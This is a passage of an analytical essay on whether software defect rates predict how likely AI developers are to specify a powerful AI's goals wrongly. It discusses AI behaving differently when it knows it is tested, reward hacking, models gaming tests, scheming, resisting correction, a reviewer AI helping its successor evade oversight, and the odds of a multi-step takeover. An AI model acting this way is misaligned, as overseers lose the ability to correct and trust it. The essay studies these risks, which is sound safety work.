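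The AI might also know that it is in a test. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even if the person hasn't changed, they may have good reason to behave differently with the larger sum. Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 during tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and no engineer can read the code that contains it. No number of successful tests would show what the capsule does when the variable is 0. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* raises the related problem that an AI may not try to escape if it knows it can't.

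These arguments show that developers can't test the decisive situation itself, but developers may still be able to test similar ones. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Developers can also observe an AI far more thoroughly than anyone has observed a friend, by running it through huge numbers of situations and changing one detail at a time. And the AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one that anyone can imagine.

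Current models provide some encouraging evidence, since they often behave well in situations unlike their training. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects to treating each strange failure as a sign that alignment is hard while learning nothing from the good behaviour. That objection seems right, but the good behaviour comes from models that could not have taken over. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with alien motives to turn down power over people.

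### Evidence that would favour each side

No AI has yet caused an irreversible disaster, but this favours neither side, because Yudkowsky also expects people to survive the failures of weak systems. It would be more informative if developers wrote down, before training a new model, how and how often they expected it to fail, based only on its predecessors. Marks's view would look better if these forecasts stayed accurate through several large jumps in ability, and Yudkowsky's would look better if new models kept failing in ways that had no milder version in earlier ones.

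Blind audits could test the same question. One group would secretly plant a flaw in a model's goals, and another would try to find it. If auditors kept succeeding as models became more capable, including with models that knew how the audits worked, that would support Anthropic's plan. A falling success rate would be a reason to stop relying on the plan. Researchers could also compare how a model behaves when it seems to believe a situation is real with how it behaves when it seems to believe it is being tested. If the difference grew with each generation of models, that would suggest that developers can learn less from tests about how models behave in real situations.

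Rajan's comparison of an older and a newer model suggests that trials with weaker systems miss a lot. But OpenAI's quick correction of GPT-4o shows that people can still repair a flawed goal after release.

The most direct measurement would use Lutz's method of tracing errors to their origins. For each failure of a released model, investigators would ask whether any feasible test on the previous model could have revealed the cause. The share of failures with such a test would be a rough estimate of how much testing one generation reveals about defects in the next. The estimate would probably be too high for a critical try, because it would omit defects that have no effect until an AI can escape correction.

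## Whether goals fail the way code does

Software defect rates could mislead even about a true critical try, because a goal specification may go wrong for different reasons than a program does. Premise 2 treats the two as comparable. Some differences make the software record too pessimistic a guide, and others make it too optimistic. A difference can change the number of defects, the fatal share *q* or the chance that people find a defect in time, and it can move two of these in opposite directions.

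### Goals that nobody writes out

Programmers make their mistakes in lines of code that they write. AI developers also write graders and behaviour documents, but a model's goals come out of training. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the likely history of the first dangerous AI. It would learn to predict text, then to answer people's questions, and then to act in the world, mainly on coding and office work. Each stage may shape what the AI wants, but none produces a file whose lines someone could count, so there is no size to multiply by a defect density.

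Learning can fill gaps that a program would leave open. If a fire breaks out near the incubator, its thermostat will keep regulating the air temperature, because nobody wrote a requirement about fires. A model that has read a lot about hospitals would probably raise the alarm anyway. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, and found that the models also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. Clymer's explanation is that a model already has the concept of following instructions from the text it has read, so a little training is enough to bring it out. Such a model might have supplied some of the requirements missing from Lutz and Mikulski's spacecraft, though many of those gaps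 were too subtle for common sense to fill.

The same process can create aims that nobody wrote. Suppose developers train a system to run the incubator and reward it whenever an excellent thermometer on the infant's skin shows that the infant is warm. In every training run, the air sensor happens to agree with the thermometer. The system could learn to keep the infant warm or to keep the air sensor's reading up, since both earn the same reward. A reviewer would find no mistake in the reward function, yet the system may have the wrong goal. Ordinary programs have no close equivalent, because a working compiler produces what the source code specifies, not just something that passes the same tests.

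Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. Many alignment researchers illustrate it with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Clymer thinks the example is weaker than it looks, because most people still want children, and want their own rather than a genetically superior donor's. That is some evidence that a learned aim can survive a great change in circumstances. But birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to replace the population, and a developer is unlikely to be satisfied with an AI that keeps to its intended goal only that closely.

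Learned goals probably have fewer omissions than a hand-written program of similar scope, but they also have a source of error that software defect counts don't include. It is therefore unclear whether an AI's goals are more or less likely to be correct on the first try than software defect rates suggest.

### How wrong a goal can be

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines several minds that each have almost all human values but lack one component. A mind that never gets bored finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another values feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but not actually doing either, so it only gives itself the feelings. A third, which Yudkowsky isn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. In each case, one omission removes nearly everything that people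 would find worthwhile about the future. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number, where one wrong digit is enough to stop a caller from reaching their friend.

Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the phone number analogy suggests. He writes that more than one possible omission would destroy all value, but that not every omission would. So even on his view *q* is below 100%, and the essay offers no way to estimate it.

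The examples also assume a mind that controls the whole future and pursues its goal to the limit. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objects to that assumption in *The bullseye framework*. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to conquer the world, but conquest would be ridiculous for one that wants to do a reasonably good job of making them in a practical amount of time. An AI also doesn't need to share every human value to be safe, only enough of them not to kill or enslave everyone. titotal points out that billions of people meet that standard without having been designed for safety.

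People are weak evidence here, because hardly any have had the power to do otherwise. Clymer, although an optimist, thinks most people would fail what he calls the "god emperor test", in which someone with unlimited power has to leave democratic institutions in charge. He hopes the first powerful AI won't have to pass this test and will only need to be trustworthy enough to help build a better AI.

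This is a version of the "basin" argument. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it tends to let people change its values. An AI whose values are slightly wrong may resist correction, but one that is not quite fully corrigible may still report its own flaws and help fix them. Developers would then not have to get the AI exactly right at the start, because they could begin anywhere in a wide basin and let each correction bring the AI closer to the bottom.

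In Clymer's scenario, developers first train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, while they can still check reliably whether the agents followed instructions. The developers then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system builds another that people can trust outside research, for example in leadership or diplomacy.

A simple model shows what the basin requires. Suppose each generation of AI removes a share *r* of the serious flaws it inherits and introduces *a* new ones. The number of flaws eventually settles at

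*a*/*r*,

whatever it was at the start. If there are ten flaws at first, and each generation removes half of them and adds one, the count goes 10, 6, 4, 3 and levels off at 2. These numbers are invented, but they show why supporters can be relaxed about the starting point. They also show that the process need not reach zero. And *r* is zero for a flaw that nobody can detect, so flaws of that kind accumulate for as long as the process continues.

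Critics of the basin argument concentrate on those hidden flaws. Ordinary testing soon reveals the visible ones, and after that the AI, much like its developers, has to guess how it will behave in conditions it has never met. One commenter on Clymer's essay recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand earned good ratings by only appearing to hold a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter expected AI to produce arguments for alignment plans that likewise only appear sound. Developers can automatically catch a model that cheats on a one-hour programming task by changing the tests, but they have no such check for whether a proposed change to an AI will make it follow complicated instructions more faithfully.

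Clymer replied that people wouldn't need to check the later work themselves. A slightly weaker AI would oversee each new one, so people would have to align only the first in the chain, which wouldn't need to be much smarter than humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Clymer was answering, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject even that first step, arguing that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too intelligent to trust. Clymer admits that by the time agents can do hard research, they might be scheming against their developers, but sees no reason to be confident of it.

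Most software defects leave most of a program's value intact, so software defect rates understate the risk of misspecifying an AI's goals if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. They overstate it if there is a basin of attraction in which an AI with roughly correct goals helps people repair them, because ordinary programs give no such help. Which is the case depends more on how many of the first goal's flaws stay hidden than on how accurate that goal is.

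### When the system searches for the defect

Adams found that a typical customer would never encounter most of the defects in IBM's software. That is less reassuring for a system that searches possible actions for the highest score, because the search may find flaws in its goal that ordinary use would not expose.

Suppose a goal specification scores one plan in a million far too highly. Someone who picks a plan without comparing many will almost never pick one of these. A system that compares *n* independent plans will come across at least one with probability

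1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*n*.

Suppose one plan in a million is bad but scores well because of a flaw in the specification. A system that samples plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan among a thousand, a 63% chance among a million and a more than 99.99% chance among ten million. If the flaw makes the bad plan outscore every sound one, the system will choose it. A larger search can therefore make a rare defect almost certain to matter, even though the specification has no more defects than before.

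Search doesn't make every defect worse. If the specification scores a good plan too low, the system passes over it and people lose some benefit. The dangerous defects give a bad plan a very high score. Two specifications with the same number of defects could therefore differ greatly in the share of those defects that are fatal.

The calculation assumes that the system searches widely and trusts the score. The blogger titotal doubts that real AI would do so, because almost any job has a time limit, and plotting to overthrow humanity uses computing power that a more honest competitor would spend on its work. But a system that compares only a thousand plans for each decision has considered a million after a thousand decisions, and has the same 63% chance of having come across an overrated one.

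A better reply is that an AI can care about what the score is for. People who know they make terrible decisions when drunk can avoid drinking before an important meeting, even though they couldn't list every decision they might regret. Similarly, an AI that wanted to do what its developers meant could reject a plan that scored well only because of an obvious mistake in the scoring. Gray Swan's cheating rates suggest that current models differ enormously in this respect. This protection fails if the AI's own understanding of what people want has the same flaw as the score, because the bad plan will then look good to the AI too.

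Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore too low for a system that optimises hard, though they might be about right for one that searches modestly and understands the purpose of its instructions.

### Pointing to what people intend

A goal specification can refer to what people intend instead of listing every case, much as one nurse can ask another to look after an infant without providing a table of temperatures. An instruction like this has fewer places for a mistake and applies to situations its author never considered.

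A goal that points to people's intentions can still refer to the wrong thing. In one scenario Clymer discusses, an AI seems to follow instructions in training but later replaces people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Approval and real satisfaction nearly always occur together during training, so a goal that refers to approval can look identical to one that refers to what people want. The goal also has to specify whose wishes count and whether the AI may change them. Unlike a wrong number in the incubator's program, which affects one setting, a wrong reference affects every decision the AI makes. Pointing to intentions therefore probably reduces the number of defects but makes a larger share of them fatal.

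### The case for a detailed specification

In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields was among the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. The following year he urged the alignment field to write a proper specification, however painful that might be. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

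Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answers Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built things that had to work in extreme conditions, including guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a component of Parker Solar Probe.

According to Byrnes, such engineers start by knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration or hostile interference it will face. They build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts, then compare the models with simulations and laboratory tests. They want detailed measurements rather than just a pass, because a small disagreement with the predictions may reveal something the models leave out. They also need scrupulous assembly and an organisation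 that investigates its near misses.

An open-ended AI has no detailed specification to start from. Byrnes imagines one that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. A sensor's designers can specify that it must report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with noise no higher than a set limit. Nobody could have written anything similar for Bezos in 1994, when the modern cloud computing business did not exist even as an idea. An AI like this would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners didn't know.

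Byrnes argues that it isn't enough to specify only what the AI must *not* do. If the AI obeys the letter of the prohibitions, a clever one will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys their spirit, the list could be the single item "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey the spirit of either list, and Byrnes doesn't see why this would be easier with 300 pages of prohibitions than with one line.

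Byrnes is convincing that relying on the letter of the law is dangerous, since a stronger search makes every loophole more dangerous, but he seems to rely too much on its spirit. Even an AI with perfect intentions has to be told which side of the road to drive on. The 52 programmers who automated speed limits disagreed about questions that goodwill alone could not settle, such as how many tickets to issue for one long stretch of speeding. A detailed specification can answer such questions. It also gives testers something definite to compare behaviour with, which Byrnes's own description of engineering requires. One commenter on his essay observed that much of the safety work on current AI is already writing a giant specification, which grows as models become more capable. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 take a middle position, explaining broad values but keeping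 some firm rules.

Another commenter suggested Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers who use them specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they design the system to keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. This takes much less foresight than describing correct behaviour in every situation, but someone still has to anticipate each hazard.

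Byrnes still thinks AI developers need high-reliability engineering. He calls its methods the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a very new situation, and thinks the task is "very difficult" even with them and hopeless without them. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* similarly calls for norms closer to NASA's than to those of machine learning. Byrnes expects the specification would have to describe the AI's motives more than its actions, and that researchers would need to understand those motives well enough to predict the results of many safe tests. He doesn't know how to achieve this. He also thinks that AI companies lack the culture, the time and generally even the desire to work this way, and that Achiam should direct the complaint at them.

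In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes separates reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. He doesn't expect gradual progress to solve this. If a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, and so on. The comparison leaves out the measurements physicists could take during the smaller tests. If they had a good theory of how the reaction spreads, they might be able to use those measurements to estimate how close they were to igniting the atmosphere. Without such a theory, they would learn very little from a series of harmless explosions, which is Byrnes's point about AI.

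Nearly all the programs in the defect surveys had a task that somebody could describe beforehand. For an AI that has to invent its own tasks, software defect rates are likely to underestimate the chance of specifying its goals incorrectly.

### Defects that hold an AI back

Defects might also protect people by making a dangerous AI less able to do harm. All complex programs have bugs and all people have mental flaws, so titotal thinks we should expect a powerful AI to have both until someone shows otherwise, and predicts that the first human-level AI will be a "buggy mess". titotal argues that development removes the flaws that interfere with an AI's main work and tends to leave the rest, much as Bobby Fischer's wild conspiracy theories didn't hurt his chess. An AI would then perform worst when it tried something far from its training, such as conquering the planet.

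Dijkstra's formula *p*^*N* applies to an AI's plans as well as to its developers' programs. If a takeover requires 50 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the plan works about 8% of the time. If the AI improves to 99.9% per step, the plan works about 95% of the time. An AI that could notice a failed step and try again would succeed even more often.

The usual reply is that a dangerous AI would already have been through debugging. An AI that works well enough to do anything important may also work well enough to be a threat. A commenter on titotal's essay added that developers would deliberately train AI in many of the skills a takeover requires, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations. Controlling a multinational company is much more like controlling people than playing chess is like judging conspiracy theories.

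Another commenter pointed out that if one AI is too flawed to end the world, people will build a more capable one. In response, titotal argued that if a flawed AI killed many people in a failed rebellion, governments would probably demand more safety research and closer monitoring, which would make later attempts harder. People would be safe as long as their defences improved faster than the AI did. That is possible, but it depends on the early failures being obvious and people responding well to them.

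Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias comes from mistakes a model makes consistently, and variance from mistakes that change between runs. The study's measure of incoherence is the share of error due to variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1.

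On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty does not fully explain the result, because when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate. In one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller versions on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause occasional "industrial accidents" and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

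This partly supports titotal, but incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its incoherence is 25%. A better model might have an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Its incoherence is 60%, although both its bias and its variance are lower. Rising incoherence therefore doesn't mean that models are getting worse at carrying out plans. The study also used models from 2025, on tasks that mostly had known answers. Combining several attempts reduced the incoherence, so an AI that checked its own work could lose much of the protection that incoherence provides. A wrong goal would remain, because it is a form of bias. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

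Software defect rates probably overstate the risk from early AI systems, which may not be capable enough to turn a bad goal into a disaster. This limit is much less likely to prevent disasters with later systems, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make them more capable.

### AI as a reviewer

AI could also make specifications much easier to check. Clymer imagines running the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed, or 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year, and thinks they could within months surpass everything the alignment field has done so far. Some research has to happen in sequence, which would reduce the gain. But hardly any of the software in the defect surveys received review on this scale, so its defect rates may overstate how many ambiguities and contradictions would remain in a specification, since AI can already find these.

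Adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots, as copies of one model tend to. If no reviewer can recognise 5% of the defects, at least 5% will get through no matter how many reviewers the developers add. AI models learn what people want largely from what people have written, so a defect that appears only in situations no human author has considered could easily be among that 5%.

Clymer suggests a way for a weaker AI to check a stronger one. Developers give the weaker AI the answers to questions it couldn't have solved alone, such as forecasting questions about events that have already happened, and it grades the stronger AI's work against them. This is a clever way to test forecasting, but it is less useful for testing goals, because nobody has a list of correct answers for how an AI far more capable than people should behave.

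A reviewer with bad goals might also have a reason to approve a bad specification. Ordinary testing tools have many defects, but they have no such motive. One of Clymer's commenters asked how anyone would tell whether an AI's proposed change made its successor safer or helped it evade oversight.

The differences do not all point the same way:

| Difference | Why software rates may be too gloomy | Why they may be too hopeful | Likely direction |
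|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns its goals | Training fills gaps that code would leave | Training can create aims nobody wrote | Unclear |
| Tolerance for error | A correctable AI can help repair its own flaws | Losing one value may ruin the outcome | Depends on how many flaws stay hidden |
| Search | An AI that understands its instructions can reject a bad plan | Strong search finds rare defects | Too hopeful |
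| Pointing to intentions | There are fewer cases to get wrong | One wrong reference affects every decision | Too gloomy about the number of defects, too hopeful about the fatal share |
| Open-ended tasks | People can still prohibit dangers they foresee | Nobody can describe the task or its conditions in advance | Too hopeful |
| Flaws in ability | A clumsy AI may fail to cause a disaster | Developers remove flaws that make AI less useful | Too gloomy for early systems, less so for later ones |
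| AI reviewers | Thorough checking becomes cheap | Reviewers may share blind spots or have bad goals | Too gloomy for contradictions, unclear for omissions |
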